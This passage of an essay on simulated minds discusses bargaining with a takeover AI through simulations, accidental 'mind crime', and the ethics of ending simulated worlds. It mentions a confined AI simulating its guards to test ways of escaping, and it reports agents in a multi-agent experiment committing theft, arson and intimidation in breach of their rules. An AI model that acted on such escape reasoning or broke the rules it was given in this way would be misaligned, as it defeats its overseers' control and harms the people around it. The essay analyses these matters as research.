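His main reason is that a 20 per cent chance of survival is ambiguous. It might mean that one civilisation in five survives. It might also mean that civilisations in our position nearly all survive or nearly all fail, and that we put the chance of the first at 20 per cent. In the second case, an AI that takes over can infer that failure was almost certain, and there may be hardly any survivors to offer it anything in return. Soares gives the example of a world that would have survived only if 75 quantum coin tosses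 had come out differently. There would then be about 4 × 10²² doomed branches of history for each surviving one, and even a survivor that gave away its whole universe would struggle to secure a single star for each doomed branch.

Matolcsi replies that the survivors don't have to be close copies of us and could be human civilisations whose histories split from ours 200 years ago. Soares answers that such civilisations would have an immense number of other doomed worlds to rescue. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, compares the arrangement to insurance. Civilisations that don't yet know their own chances would all want the eventual survivors to offer planets on behalf of the others, and he thinks it would be enough if one in a thousand survived. By the earlier formula, each survivor would then have to offer just under a thousand planets, a tiny amount for a civilisation with billions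 of galaxies. Soares objects that nobody shares a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker who already has a throat tumour, and he thinks other civilisations may see ours that way.

The proposal works best if civilisations don't all fail together. The title of a May 2025 forum post, *If one surviving civilization can rescue others, shouldn't civilizations randomize?*, raises the possibility that they should make their choices partly at random. Suppose ten civilisations each choose a plan with a 10 per cent chance of success. If they all choose the same plan, and it works either for all of them or for none, the chance that at least one survives is 10 per cent. If they choose ten different plans that succeed or fail independently, that chance rises to about 65 per cent.

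Soares later withdrew one of his objections after Matolcsi convinced him it was wrong while they were negotiating a bet on the question. He had argued that survivors couldn't tell which of the countless possible AIs had really existed, so they would waste resources rewarding AIs that never had any humans to spare. Soares still expects that if anyone does give up resources to save us, it will probably be aliens with strange purposes.

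### Could a hostile AI outbid the survivors?

Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, pointed out that an AI that had wiped out humanity could also simulate young AIs like its former self and let them pursue their goals undisturbed. If humans rarely win, the AIs own nearly everything and can easily run more simulations than the surviving humans.

Matolcsi answers that running simulations takes few resources, but rewarding the AIs inside them takes many. Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred survives, and it runs 20 simulations that each offer ten planets, or 200 planets in all. The AIs that took over the other 99 civilisations would give up 99 planets in total by sparing people. To make killing people the better choice, they would have to promise at least 101 planets to simulated AIs that did so, which is slightly more than the 99 they would save. Survivors can therefore make such a counter-offer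 a net loss by offering a little over twice the minimum needed to make sparing people worthwhile.

A paperclip maximiser might promise planets only to other paperclip maximisers, so that the planets would still be used for paperclips. But the promise wouldn't influence them, because the planets would become paperclips whoever held them. An AI that wants to survive could be influenced, because another AI can offer it a safe life using few resources, and it has no reason to prefer a human's offer. Matolcsi says he doesn't know how to reason about AIs that reward copies of themselves in this way.

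Some AIs may not respond to any of these offers. An AI that cares only about the next hour has nothing to gain from planets it would receive later. *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, a February 2026 forum post, discusses this possibility for AIs that seek reward. Other commenters on Matolcsi's post expected an AI to dismiss the whole argument, as most people would, and he agreed that this was one of the most serious objections.

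### Whether anyone would keep the promise

Survivors would have to keep their side of the bargain after the danger had passed. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, advised people not to commit to the scheme in advance. He thought such bargains could be dangerous, and would promise only to think carefully about the argument later. Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, doubted that anyone could commit even if they wanted to. He compared the promise to a child telling his future self to spend all his money on comic books and action figures, an instruction the adult will ignore.

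Matolcsi replied that an adult might well keep a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his wealth on action figures. Dai answered that this fraction seems trivial to us partly because each extra dollar benefits us less, whereas future utilitarians may value every planet equally. Matolcsi later weakened his promise. He promised that if humanity survives, he lives to see it, and no serious new objection has turned up, he will remember how frightening the present was, argue for the scheme, and spend a significant share of his own resources on it if necessary.

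The scheme can still work if the AI doubts the promise, but it takes more simulations. If the AI thinks there is an even chance that the simulators will keep their promise, ten promised planets are worth five to it, and the chance of being simulated must exceed 1 in 6 instead of 1 in 11. At 1 per cent survival, each survivor would need to run 20 simulations instead of 10.

### Planets that could have held people

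On the total view, every planet that a survivor gives to an unaligned AI could have held billions of happy people. Matolcsi agrees that the trade is bad for a total utilitarian. How bad it is depends on how many planets the survivors give away. At 1 per cent survival, giving ten planets for each of ten simulations would use 100 planets to save 99 Earths, nearly an even exchange. At the same rate, the 100 simulations needed to make the AI think it is probably simulated would use 1,000 planets to save the same 99 Earths.

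He would give up a small fraction of the universe anyway, because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die, and the trade seems reasonable to him. He doesn't need everybody to agree, since a minority of survivors could contribute from their own share. He also thinks that anyone who warns parents that AI will kill their children, but wouldn't give up a hundred-millionth of the future's resources to save them, should admit that the children aren't their main concern.

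### Making the bargain without simulated people

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Matolcsi published his post, thinks the simulations are mostly a distraction. In his view, the useful part of the proposal is a trade between worlds that can't communicate, in which each side predicts what the other would do and acts accordingly. People on the forum call this acausal trade, and it doesn't require either side to wonder whether it is in a simulation. The survivors work out that a certain kind of AI would spare its humans in return for ten planets of paperclips, so they make the paperclips. An AI elsewhere works out that they would do so, and spares its humans.

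Greenblatt agrees that accurate predictions would be enough for an AI that reasons well about such trades, and notes that this could avoid the ethical problem of creating conscious AIs. Using predictions would also avoid creating worlds of people for those AIs to take over. If Habryka is right, the simulators could get what they want without any simulated people, so a rule like the Nuremberg Code's ban on unnecessary experiments would forbid creating any.

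Matolcsi replies that an AI that has only just taken over may not reason perfectly, and might take the possibility that it is in a simulation more seriously than a bargain with people it will never meet. Matolcsi adds that the survivors may have to simulate an AI to predict it.

His second reply justifies simulating the AI, but not 8 billion people around it. To predict what an AI would do after a takeover, the survivors might only need to supply its messages, camera images and sensor readings, most of which they could generate without creating any minds. His first reply is a better reason for a full simulation, since an AI that responds only to the chance of being in a full simulation has to believe that somebody runs them. But that AI can't observe whether the people in its world are conscious, so the survivors don't need to include conscious people if they can make unconscious ones convincing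 enough.

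## Simulations that may hold conscious beings by accident

Matolcsi's simulators would know that they were creating people, so they could at least ask whether they should. An AI built only to predict people might create some without anyone considering whether it should. Bostrom calls this "mind crime" in *Superintelligence*. An entry on GreaterWrong, a forum site, describes a typical case, in which an advanced AI has to predict how people will behave and simulates them in such detail that the simulated people are conscious. They suffer through whatever situations the AI tests, and then it discards them.

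Most dangers from AI depend on what it does outside its computer, so one common precaution is to seal it off. This doesn't prevent mind crime, because the victims are inside the computer. It might even make the problem worse. Saad suggests that a confined AI could test ways of escaping by running simulations, which might include detailed models of its guards.

### How a prediction could become a person

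In *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky compares predicting people with predicting planets. Early astronomers used systems of circles that looked little like the real solar system. Later ones used the laws of gravity to calculate where each planet should be. Their model was so accurate that small errors in its predictions for Uranus led them to Neptune. The model worked because it had a part for each planet, and each part moved as the planet did.

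An accurate model of a man might likewise need parts that work as his mind does. It would have to predict what he says when asked whether he is conscious, and it might get the answer right for much the same reason he does. Searching for a good model could also do more harm than running the final one. Suppose an AI wants to predict what the man will write next, so it tries a million detailed models of him, keeps the one that best fits his emails and deletes the rest. If the models are conscious, the AI has killed nearly a million people.

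One objection is that a predictive model leaves out so much detail that it is too abstract to be conscious. Yudkowsky replies that this would be convenient, but nobody knows it to be true. He is right that labeling part of a program "abstract" doesn't settle the question, since that part still exists in the computer and affects the other parts. But most predictions about people don't require anything like a mind. A shop can predict its umbrella sales from the weather forecast. The risk of creating a conscious being by accident is greatest when a system has to predict how a particular person will respond to something new, as in a negotiation.

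A commenter on the post noted that novelists also model people, and often make them suffer, but thought human imagination was probably not detailed enough for this to matter.

### A test that may err in only one direction

Yudkowsky proposes a safeguard called a "nonperson predicate", a test that returns 0 or 1 for any model an AI might run. It must return 1 for every model that is a person, but it may return either value for any other model. A result of 0 therefore means the model is safe to run, while 1 means only that it might be a person.

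Here is a crude example. The test returns 0 if a model stores fewer than a hundred numbers, and 1 otherwise.

| Model | Is it a person? | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thermostat's model of a room | No | 0 | The AI may run it |
| An epidemic model with three groups of people | No | 0 | The AI may run it |
| A global weather forecast | No | 1 | A false alarm, which the rules allow |
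| A shopkeeper's brain, neuron by neuron | Suppose so | 1 | The AI may not run it |

If the test ever returned 0 for the shopkeeper, it would have failed, even if it classified every other model correctly. The false alarm about the weather is only a nuisance, and a second test could remove it by clearing programs that only calculate the movement of air. Yudkowsky would allow a collection of tests, with a model cleared as soon as any one of them returns 0.

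Under that rule, small errors add up. If each of ten tests has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly clearing a person, the chance that at least one will can be as high as 1 in 100. An AI that considered a million conscious models might then run 10,000 of them.

A test that always returned 1 would never clear a person, but it would stop the AI from modelling anything. Yudkowsky admits that he has no test that is both safe and useful. Such a test would have to rely on a feature that every person has and many useful models lack, and theories of consciousness disagree about what that feature is. A biological naturalist could propose clearing anything without a living body, but this would clear every program, including simulated people, if Chalmers is right that they can be conscious. The cautious solution is to clear only models that no credible theory counts as conscious. That would clear the thermostat,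 but probably not the detailed models of individuals that the test is for.

Another commenter asked why people had to solve this problem when a clever AI could do it for them. Someone replied that the AI would have to work out what consciousness is without simulating anything conscious. A further comment makes the test look less restrictive, because the test would only stop the AI from running a forbidden model. The AI could still reason about people in general terms, as a historian does.

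The word "person" may also be too narrow. A perfect test for persons could allow a detailed model of a dog in pain. Anyone who wants to prevent suffering needs a test that also returns 1 for dogs, but that test would block a larger number of harmless models.

### Minds among a program's working parts

Arbital's *Mindcrime* describes two further ways an AI might create conscious beings by accident. Some of the AI's own parts might be conscious, or it might simulate whole civilisations, for example because it suspects that one of them is simulating it. The second possibility is awkward for Matolcsi, whose plan relies on AIs having that suspicion.

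Brian Tomasik has written about the second possibility under the name "suffering subroutines". A subroutine is a piece of a program that does one job for the rest, such as sorting a list. On the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky gives the example of a subroutine that shares out memory among a group of computers. The most efficient design for it might be an agent that reflects on itself, and the AI would destroy that agent whenever a better version was available. He thinks this might be less serious if such agents felt neither pleasure nor pain. That would be less reassuring to someone who agrees with Chalmers that Vulcans, who feel neither, still matter morally.

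Nobody has shown that any subroutine is conscious, and those that allocate memory today mostly keep lists of which memory is free. Few researchers have studied whether a subroutine could be conscious. When Harris and Anthis searched Google Scholar in 2020, "robot rights" returned 939 results and "suffering subroutines" returned 18. Four scientific databases had nothing on suffering subroutines.

Saad points out that an AI could behave well towards everyone outside it and still mistreat its own parts. Its makers might have given it the values of a decent person who doesn't care about subroutines, or it might wrongly treat all its parts as unconscious. It might also mistake bad experiences for good ones. OpenAI once made a similar mistake when a flipped sign in training caused a language model to be rewarded for negative language while the developers were asleep.

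A subtler mistake would be for an AI to set the neutral point of welfare too low. Suppose a subroutine's welfare is −2, but the AI takes −5 to be neutral. It will count each such subroutine as +3. If it makes a thousand more, it will record a gain of 3,000 points when it has added 2,000 points of misery. This mistake is worse than believing that its subroutines feel nothing, because an AI with that belief would make only as many as it needed.

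Saad's estimates of 60 per cent for feasibility and 40 per cent for unwitting use imply a 24 per cent chance that people will run conscious simulations on a large scale without realising it.

### From 25 agents to a billion

People already run simulated societies. The best-known early one is Smallville, a small town on a computer, which Joon Sung Park and colleagues described in *Generative Agents* (2023). It looked like the computer game *The Sims* and had 25 inhabitants. A language model, a program trained to continue text, decided what each of them did. *Infected Smallville* (2025), which adds the threat of disease to the same town, sets out how an agent worked:

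1. The program stored the agent's experiences as text, including what it did, what it saw and whom it talked to.
2. The language model drew general conclusions from these memories, such as what the agent was like.
3. It used the conclusions to plan the agent's day.
4. It produced the agent's next action as a sentence, with emojis for what the agent was doing and a movement on the map. The program added the action to the agent's memories, and the cycle began again.

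In one well-known episode, news of a party spread through the town as agents invited one another and arranged to go.

Later simulations are far larger. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes AgentSociety, in which more than 10,000 agents work, shop and travel around a city, and OASIS, which can hold up to a million. In OASIS, false information has spread and opinions have become polarised. It saves computation by leaving many agents inactive at any given time and using a language model for only some actions.

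*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) simulated how opinions spread among a billion agents. Each agent had a profile taken from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, and agreed, disagreed or was neutral about a statement such as "AI automation will lead to mass unemployment". The best-connected fifth of the agents were influencers. In each round, 1 per cent of the influencers, or about 2 million, tried to sway the agents connected to them.

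The billion agents shared only 10,000 profiles, so each profile was used by about 100,000 agents. Each agent also held one of three opinions, which made at most 30,000 combinations of profile and opinion. Agents with the same combination differed only in their places in the network. Most interactions were handled by a small program trained to imitate the language model's answers, rather than by the model itself. When Guan and colleagues tested this substitution on 10,000 agents, opinions changed in much the same way whether the small program handled none of the interactions or all of them.

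The number of agents in a simulation is a poor guide to how many minds it might contain. An agent that consists of a shared profile and one of three opinions is only slightly more complex than a thermostat. If any agents in these societies are conscious, they are more likely to be in a town of ten agents that use a language model at every step than in the population of a billion.

### Five towns of ten agents

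*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes one such set of towns, which went badly. Five towns of ten agents ran for 15 days each under the same rules, which forbade theft, violence, arson and deception. Agents had to keep earning energy, and they "died" if they ran out or if the others voted to remove them. The towns differed only in the language model their agents used. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

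| Language model | Agents left after 15 days | Crimes | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes on 58 proposals |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | More than 680 | Moderate voting |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | A few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Very few | No votes |
| All four mixed | 3 | A rapid rise, then a plateau | Many votes, little agreement |

The totals for the Gemini and Grok towns come from Euronews (2026). The Grok town was empty within four days. These results come from one run per town, though Akkil and colleagues ran each several times and found the same general pattern.

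Verdict reports that one agent in the mixed town voted to remove itself and its partner. The survivors later approved a welcome procedure for a new member and published a letter telling the newcomer that its arrival would change everything, but no new agent ever appeared.

The OECD's partly AI-generated database entry *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026) classifies the arson, assaults and deaths in the towns as harm that really happened. The events did happen in Chalmers's sense, since he counts events in a virtual world as real. But an assault harms its victim only if the victim has welfare, and the crime figures can't show whether these victims do.

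### Text about suffering

A punch in one of these towns is a record that one agent used a tool called "punch" on another. If a programmer renamed the tool "wave" and changed nothing else, the language model would write about waving instead, and the town would look much friendlier. But relabelling the files in an emulation of a human brain wouldn't change the signals from a simulated burn, or whatever made the burn hurt.

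A language model was trained on many descriptions of hungry people, so it can write convincingly about hunger for an agent that is low on energy. A novelist can do the same without being hungry. Even if the model is conscious, its experiences may not match the character's, just as an actor who plays a dying man may be upset by the part but isn't dying.

Suffering could also occur in a program that produces no text. If Tomasik's subroutines are possible, one that only outputs a sorted list might be miserable and unable to report it. Whether a program complains would be weak evidence of whether it suffers.

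Chandaria and colleagues tried to estimate the probability that current language models are conscious. Their method combines how likely someone thinks each type of theory is with how well a system meets that theory's conditions. Depending on these inputs, the result ranges from below 1 per cent to about 80 per cent. They stress that this spread shows how much the assumptions matter, and isn't an established range for the true probability. But it does mean that anyone who is very confident that the towns hold conscious beings, or that they don't, is relying heavily on one theory.

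It is also unclear how many minds there would be. Chandaria and colleagues describe recent work in which Chalmers considers several candidates for the subject a user talks to: the language model itself, the hardware it runs on, a single conversation, or a "virtual instance" that continues from one conversation to another. The town where all ten agents used Claude might contain one subject if the subject is the model, or ten if it is the virtual instance. Chalmers favours virtual instances when only one model is involved. This would fit the towns' agents fairly well, because each one keeps its own memories.

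### Worms, flies and mice

An emulation of a fly's brain can't describe feelings, but it copies some of the workings of a creature that may have them.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. The map alone isn't enough to reproduce the worm, because it doesn't show how strong each connection is or how chemicals in the body change the way neurons respond.

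In 2024, the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. That same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a computer model from this kind of map. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires when the total reaches a threshold. When the researchers switched on the neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to neurons that trigger feeding, and experiments on living flies confirmed many of the model's predictions. The model leaves out hormones and learning, so it is far from a complete fly. A simulated mouse is much further off, since a map published in 2025 covers only a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain.

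A fly model is conscious only if flies are conscious and the model copies whatever makes them so. Both conditions are uncertain. Many scientists and philosophers signed a declaration in New York in 2024 that there is at least a realistic possibility that insects are conscious. Suppose someone puts the chance that flies are conscious at 30 per cent, and the chance that the model copies what makes them conscious at 10 per cent, because it leaves so much out. She should then give the model a 3 per cent chance of being conscious. A more accurate model would raise the 10 per cent figure, but no higher than the chance she gives to a program being conscious at all.

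Sandberg's principle of analogy, which gives an emulated mouse the same protection as a laboratory mouse, would give an emulated fly little protection, because laboratories have few rules for treating flies. Fly models are also very easy to copy. If each run had a 3 per cent chance of being conscious, a million runs of the sugar experiment would contain an expected 30,000 conscious flies, though probably either all of the runs or none of them would be conscious. Fortunately, the experiment only makes the model act as if it tasted sugar, but a researcher should think harder before running a million simulations of an injured fly.

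### What the public and researchers expect

*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) says that many people think AI could never be conscious. Other surveys suggest many think it could. For *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 3,500 American adults in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, one in five thought that some AI systems were already sentient. Sixty-nine per cent would support banning sentient AI, and 38 per cent would support giving AI legal rights if it became sentient. These answers are compatible, since someone can oppose creating a being and still want the law to protect it once it exists.

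Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public when AI systems with experiences would exist. The median answers were:

| When | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| By 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

In both groups, more people supported protecting the welfare of such systems than opposed it, but support for protecting animals and the environment was much higher. Most people in both groups wanted developers to take precautions now.

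The researchers' 70 per cent for 2100 is close to the 65 per cent in Caviola and Saad's survey. This is somewhat reassuring, because AI researchers in general are less likely to answer such questions out of an interest in digital minds. But all of these questions were about AI systems, and most respondents were probably thinking of chatbots. Few would have pictured people simulated in the course of making a prediction, so the surveys are weak evidence of whether the public would want to protect such people.

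### Rules for minds that nobody meant to make

In 2021, Thomas Metzinger proposed a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Because the risk has to be known, a company could keep making models of its customers if it sincerely believed that the models felt nothing.

Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, reject the ban. They think research could show which features a system needs in order to be conscious, and engineers could then leave those features out. Stopping the research wouldn't stop the accidents, either. They give the example of Perceiver, an AI design that included parts of a "global workspace" without its makers intending it. A global workspace is a shared channel through which the different parts of a mind exchange information, and one leading theory holds that it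 produces consciousness. Butlin and Lappas propose five principles for research organisations to adopt voluntarily:

- **Objectives:** Put research that could prevent the mistreatment of conscious AI first.
- **Development:** Build conscious systems only if this contributes significantly to that research, and only with effective measures to limit suffering.
- **Phased approach:** Move gradually towards systems that are more likely to be conscious, and consult outside experts along the way.
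- **Knowledge sharing:** Publish findings, but keep back details that would help careless people build conscious systems.
- **Communication:** Don't claim to be certain that a system is conscious or that it isn't.

They add that an organisation that comes to believe it has built a conscious system by accident should generally pause its work and not release the system.

These are sensible rules for a laboratory building one system that it suspects may be conscious. They fit mind crime less well, because an inspector could examine an AI thoroughly, conclude that it is unconscious, and never look at the people it models. To catch this, the inspector would have to check what the AI runs internally when it makes predictions, which brings back the problem of the nonperson predicate. The principles are also voluntary, so careless organisations are the least likely to follow them.

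Chomanski argues that competing institutions are more likely to protect emulated people than a single central one. He uses the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, on which one person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs that only he can provide and that he is free to withhold. An emulated person needs a computer to run on, so she is extremely vulnerable if a single owner controls the only computer available, and less vulnerable if several independent owners could host her.

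Competition among hosts would help an emulation that can ask to move, but not a conscious model that exists for half a second inside a company's prediction software, because nobody would know to offer to host her. Having more owners also means more computers on which somebody might secretly copy her. Accidental minds need somebody with the power to inspect computers, even if competing hosts look after the minds the inspectors find.

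### The cost of caution if nobody is there

Fernandez and colleagues compare four futures, which differ in whether AI is conscious and whether society believes it is. They rank the future in which AI is conscious but society denies it as the worst, followed by the one in which society wrongly believes that AI is conscious. They mainly advise against building conscious AI intentionally, but following this advice wouldn't prevent people from building it by accident.

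Wrongly believing that AI systems are conscious could do harm beyond diverting resources. Butlin and Lappas warn that it could slow progress, and Chandaria and colleagues add that giving AI systems rights could make it harder to monitor them or test them by deceiving them. In the five-town experiment, according to Verdict, agents using Claude obeyed the rules in their own town but committed theft and intimidation in the mixed one. If concern for the agents had stopped the experiment, people might have learned this only after putting similar agents to work.

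How much caution is worthwhile depends on the harm it causes. Suppose a ban on simulating a million language-model agents would delay a vaccine, and 1,000 people outside the simulation would die as a result. At 10 points per life, as before, the ban loses 10,000 points. If the agents are conscious, each will have a very bad week, worth −0.01 points, so the total harm to them is also 10,000 points. With a 1 per cent chance that they are conscious, the expected harm is only 100 points, so on the total view the ban is a bad idea. It is still a bad idea at 80 per cent, where the expected harm is 8,000 points. If the simulation lasts four weeks instead of one, the expected harm at 80 per cent rises to 32,000 points, which justifies the ban, but at 1 per cent it rises only to 400, which does not.

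Less demanding precautions are worth taking even if the chance that the simulated people are conscious is 1 per cent. The researchers could spend a day replacing the language model with a small program like the one that Guan and colleagues used. If this gave the same results without delaying the vaccine, it would remove most of the risk that somebody in the simulation was suffering, without harming anyone outside it.

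## Ending a simulated world that is going badly

A researcher who finds out that her simulation contains conscious people can no longer avoid creating them. Suppose she simulates an island of 1,000 such people, and an unexpected famine starts. She can let the simulation continue, intervene, pause it, save the island's state and shut down, or delete everything.

In 1999, Anders Sandberg deleted a copy of a neural network from his computer. He felt a "tinge of bad conscience" and wondered whether he had killed something, Merali reports in *What are the ethics of creating new life in a simulated universe?* He almost certainly hadn't, since small networks of that time did very little. He had also deleted only a copy, which matters a good deal if the thing deleted is a person.

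### Whether switching off is killing

Richard Bartle co-wrote MUD, a shared virtual world, in 1978. In his lecture *How to be a god* (2020), he imagines a world of 10 billion thinking characters whose planet-sized computer has become too expensive to run. Switching it off would in effect kill them all. Its makers could save a snapshot first and reload it when they had more money, and the characters wouldn't notice a gap. But Bartle suggests that if the money never came, leaving them in storage would be pretty much the same as destroying them.

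That seems right, though it has the odd result that nobody can tell on the day of the shutdown whether the maker has killed anyone. It is easier to treat a pause as a risk of death. If there is a 10 per cent chance that nobody will ever restart the island, pausing it causes an expected 100 deaths. The risk includes technical failures. In an article on the University of Essex website, Bartle asks what happens if the original software is gone, since a saved world is useless without a program that can run it.

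In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says death is usually considered bad because it may involve suffering and because it irreversibly stops someone's experience and identity. The island's maker can avoid the suffering, since switching off a computer needn't hurt. The remaining harm is what people lose, which depends on what she does.

| What the maker does | The islanders' future | Their plans | Their relationships |
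|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses, then resumes | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Saves and never resumes | Lost | Unfinished | Ended |
| Reloads a five-month-old save | Kept, except by babies born since | Recent ones forgotten | Five months lost |
| Restarts from the first day | Lost, unless history repeats exactly | Unfinished | Ended |
| Deletes everything | Lost | Unfinished | Ended |

Reloading an old save would return the people in a simulated world to an earlier state. Schwitzgebel, in *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, describes Shriya, a conscious AI who dies in a parachuting accident and wakes from a backup made five months earlier. She has to retake her knitting course, and she doesn't remember promising to give lectures in China. If the backup were ten years old, she would have lost much more, and if it dated from when she was five, using it would be much more like death. Schwitzgebel suggests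 that, with backups, death might be a matter of degree.

When a whole island goes back five months, everyone forgets Shriya's promise, so nobody can remind her of it. Bartle notes that only the characters born since the save would cease to exist. The people who died since the save would also come back, so the maker could reload the island as it was before the famine and fix the harvest. She would save everyone who had starved but lose the few babies born since. She could store the babies separately, but she would then have to explain them to women who were still pregnant. The islanders would still have gone hungry, even though none of them would remember it.

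Bartle points out that if a world is deterministic, meaning that its code and starting conditions fix everything that happens, its makers could get back to the present by restarting it from the first day. This would put everyone through every illness and bereavement a second time. Restoring a saved state would bring people back without repeating that suffering.

Deleting a simulated person can be less serious when copies of that person exist. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine someone who splits into five nearly identical people, one of whom is killed ten minutes later. They think this is less of a tragedy than the death of someone who never split. Erasing a stored copy that has never run seems to harm nobody, as long as the person is alive elsewhere and doesn't need it as a backup. If she does need it, erasing it puts her at risk, and Schwitzgebel thinks that would wrong her even if she never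 found out.

### When stopping is the lesser evil

Saad argues that shutting down a simulated world can be better than letting it continue. He is discussing inhabitants who might provoke their simulators into a shutdown, but his reasoning applies at least as well to a simulator deciding whether to end a world. To the objection that a shutdown cuts lives short, Saad replies that every world ends eventually, and a last generation will have its lives cut short whenever it does. So a shutdown should be compared with how the world would otherwise go on, and it may be better if that future would contain more bad than good.

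His reply is fair but incomplete. The good years before the end still count, and so does the fact that the maker would be killing people she is responsible for. Past misery gives her no reason to end the island, since ending it won't undo the famine. When she adds up the good and bad in the islanders' lives, she should count only what is still to come.

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 islanders have good lives ahead of them, worth 5 points each, and the other 100 have terrible lives ahead of them, worth −20 points each. For simplicity, assume nobody else will be born.

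| Option | Total welfare still to come | Misery still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Let the island run | +2,500 | 2,000 |
| Delete it | 0 | 0 |
| Pause only the 100 | +4,500, less their friends' grief | Only the grief |
| Cure the 100 | +5,000 | 0 |

If the maker can only run or delete the island, on the total view she should run it. She should delete it if the terrible lives were worse than −45 each. The answer would also change on a view Saad describes, on which each extra bit of happiness adds less value than the one before, while extra suffering counts in full. If the good lives counted for only 40 per cent of their welfare, because the outside world already had plenty of happiness, the total would be −200.

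On a strict suffering-focused view, she should delete the island, because the 900 good lives can't make up for 2,000 points of misery. Deleting it would kill 900 people who are doing well. Many people who give priority to preventing suffering would refuse, since they also accept a rule against killing.

A vote among the islanders wouldn't settle the question either. If people voted according to their own prospects, the island would keep running by 900 votes to 100. But it's hard to see why a majority should be able to keep 100 people in torment, or why the 100 should be able to have everyone else killed. It would be better to let each islander decide about her own life, by offering a painless exit to anyone who wanted one. Some of the 100 might turn it down, because people often want to go on living even when their lives are going very badly.

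The vote might also differ if it took place before anybody knew who would suffer. Each islander's expected score would then be 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 2.5 points, so someone who cared only about her own expected score would vote to continue. Not everyone would take that gamble. Nine good lives for each terrible one is well above the three to one that participants wanted in the experiments by Caviola and colleagues, but far below the hundred to one that people wanted in the pilot about pushing a button.

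Under all these views, curing the 100 is better than deleting the island. Shutdown is the lesser evil only if the maker can neither help the people who are suffering nor separate them from the rest.

### Stopping too soon

Saad warns that even when shutdown looks best, trying to bring it about too early could be a grave error. He compares the situation to being on a slowly leaking ship. Jumping overboard with a life vest may be your best option now, but if you wait, somebody may fix the leak or find a lifeboat.

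The island's maker is better off than the passenger because she can pause the island while she thinks. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the island's future is worth +2,500 and a 60 per cent chance that it is worth −2,000. Letting it run has an expected value of −200, so deleting it, at 0, looks better. But if she pauses it until she knows which future to expect, and resumes it only if that future is good, the expected value is 0.4 × 2,500, or 1,000, which she would lose by deleting the island today.

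Finding out may be hard. The most reliable method would be to run a copy of the island and watch, but that would put a second set of people through the future she was worried about. She would have to rely on cruder models or spend the pause working out how to grow more food.

Sandberg tells Merali there is reason for some optimism because intelligent beings tend to change their surroundings to suit themselves. A maker who judged fourteenth-century Europe by the years of the Black Death would have expected a much worse future than the one that followed. But this is only a tendency, and it does little to help people whose rulers have all the power and like things as they are.

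Saad also mentions the unilateralist's curse. If many well-meaning people can each take a drastic step alone, the one who most overestimates its benefits will probably take it. Suppose five engineers can each delete the island, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 41 per cent. Requiring three of them to agree would lower the chance of a wrongful deletion to under 1 per cent. A pause is easier to reverse, so one engineer could reasonably be allowed to order one.

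Waiting to intervene can also go wrong. In *Reinstalling Eden* (2013), a short story by Schwitzgebel and Bakker, a man inherits a simulated paradise, gives its inhabitants science and makes their world run faster. They start rewriting their own minds. He wants to shut the world down or return them to their earlier innocence, but asks himself what right he has to "lobotomize millions of sentient entities". They merge into a single being, which escapes and sets off a nuclear weapon over Jerusalem. His scruple was a good reason not to delete or rewrite them, but a much weaker reason not to pause them while he decided.

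### Repairing the world and asking the people in it

A maker who can stop a world can usually do a lot more. Schwitzgebel and Garza write that her powers would likely include adjusting people's minds, controlling their environment, bringing back the dead and returning to a save point. Bartle suggests she could even make a murderer die and his victim recover.

Stopping a simulation takes less skill than repairing it. Anyone can unplug a machine, but curing depression in a simulated brain may require knowing how the brain works, and a maker who scanned it from a living person may know very little about that. She can probably still improve the simulated world around it, for example by adding grain to a warehouse. If she understands neither the minds nor the world, she can still pause the simulation.

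Changing the islanders' surroundings is safer than changing the islanders themselves. Bartle argues that taking away a character's free will kills the person they were, and he wonders whether this also rules out editing a cruel man to make him kinder. A small edit surely isn't killing, since medicines often change people's moods. But replacing most of a man's values to end a war might leave someone new in his place.

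The maker couldn't ask the islanders for consent before they existed, but she can ask them now. She would first have to tell them that they live in a simulation, which may frighten them, and Bartle warns that they might not believe her. Young children and unborn generations can't answer. If she privately asked a copy of the island instead, planning to delete it afterwards, she would have to treat the people in the copy just as well as the originals, because they would be just as conscious.

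The maker needn't ask the islanders about every decision. An islander with a broken leg would like it mended, so she can mend it without asking. But she should ask him before ending his life, and if she can't, she should assume that he wants to live, unless he has shown otherwise or his suffering is so extreme that almost anybody would want it to stop.

### Worlds that nobody outside can inspect

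All this assumes that the maker can see what is happening on the island, which encryption could prevent. Suppose you want a stranger to add 3 and 4 without learning either number. You add a secret 50 to each and send 53 and 54. The stranger sends back 107, and you subtract 100 to get 7. Fully homomorphic encryption does something similar for any computation, so a computer could in principle run a whole village while its owner saw only scrambled numbers. jessicata (2025) argues in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* that if digital computers can be conscious, encrypted versions of their programs can be too.

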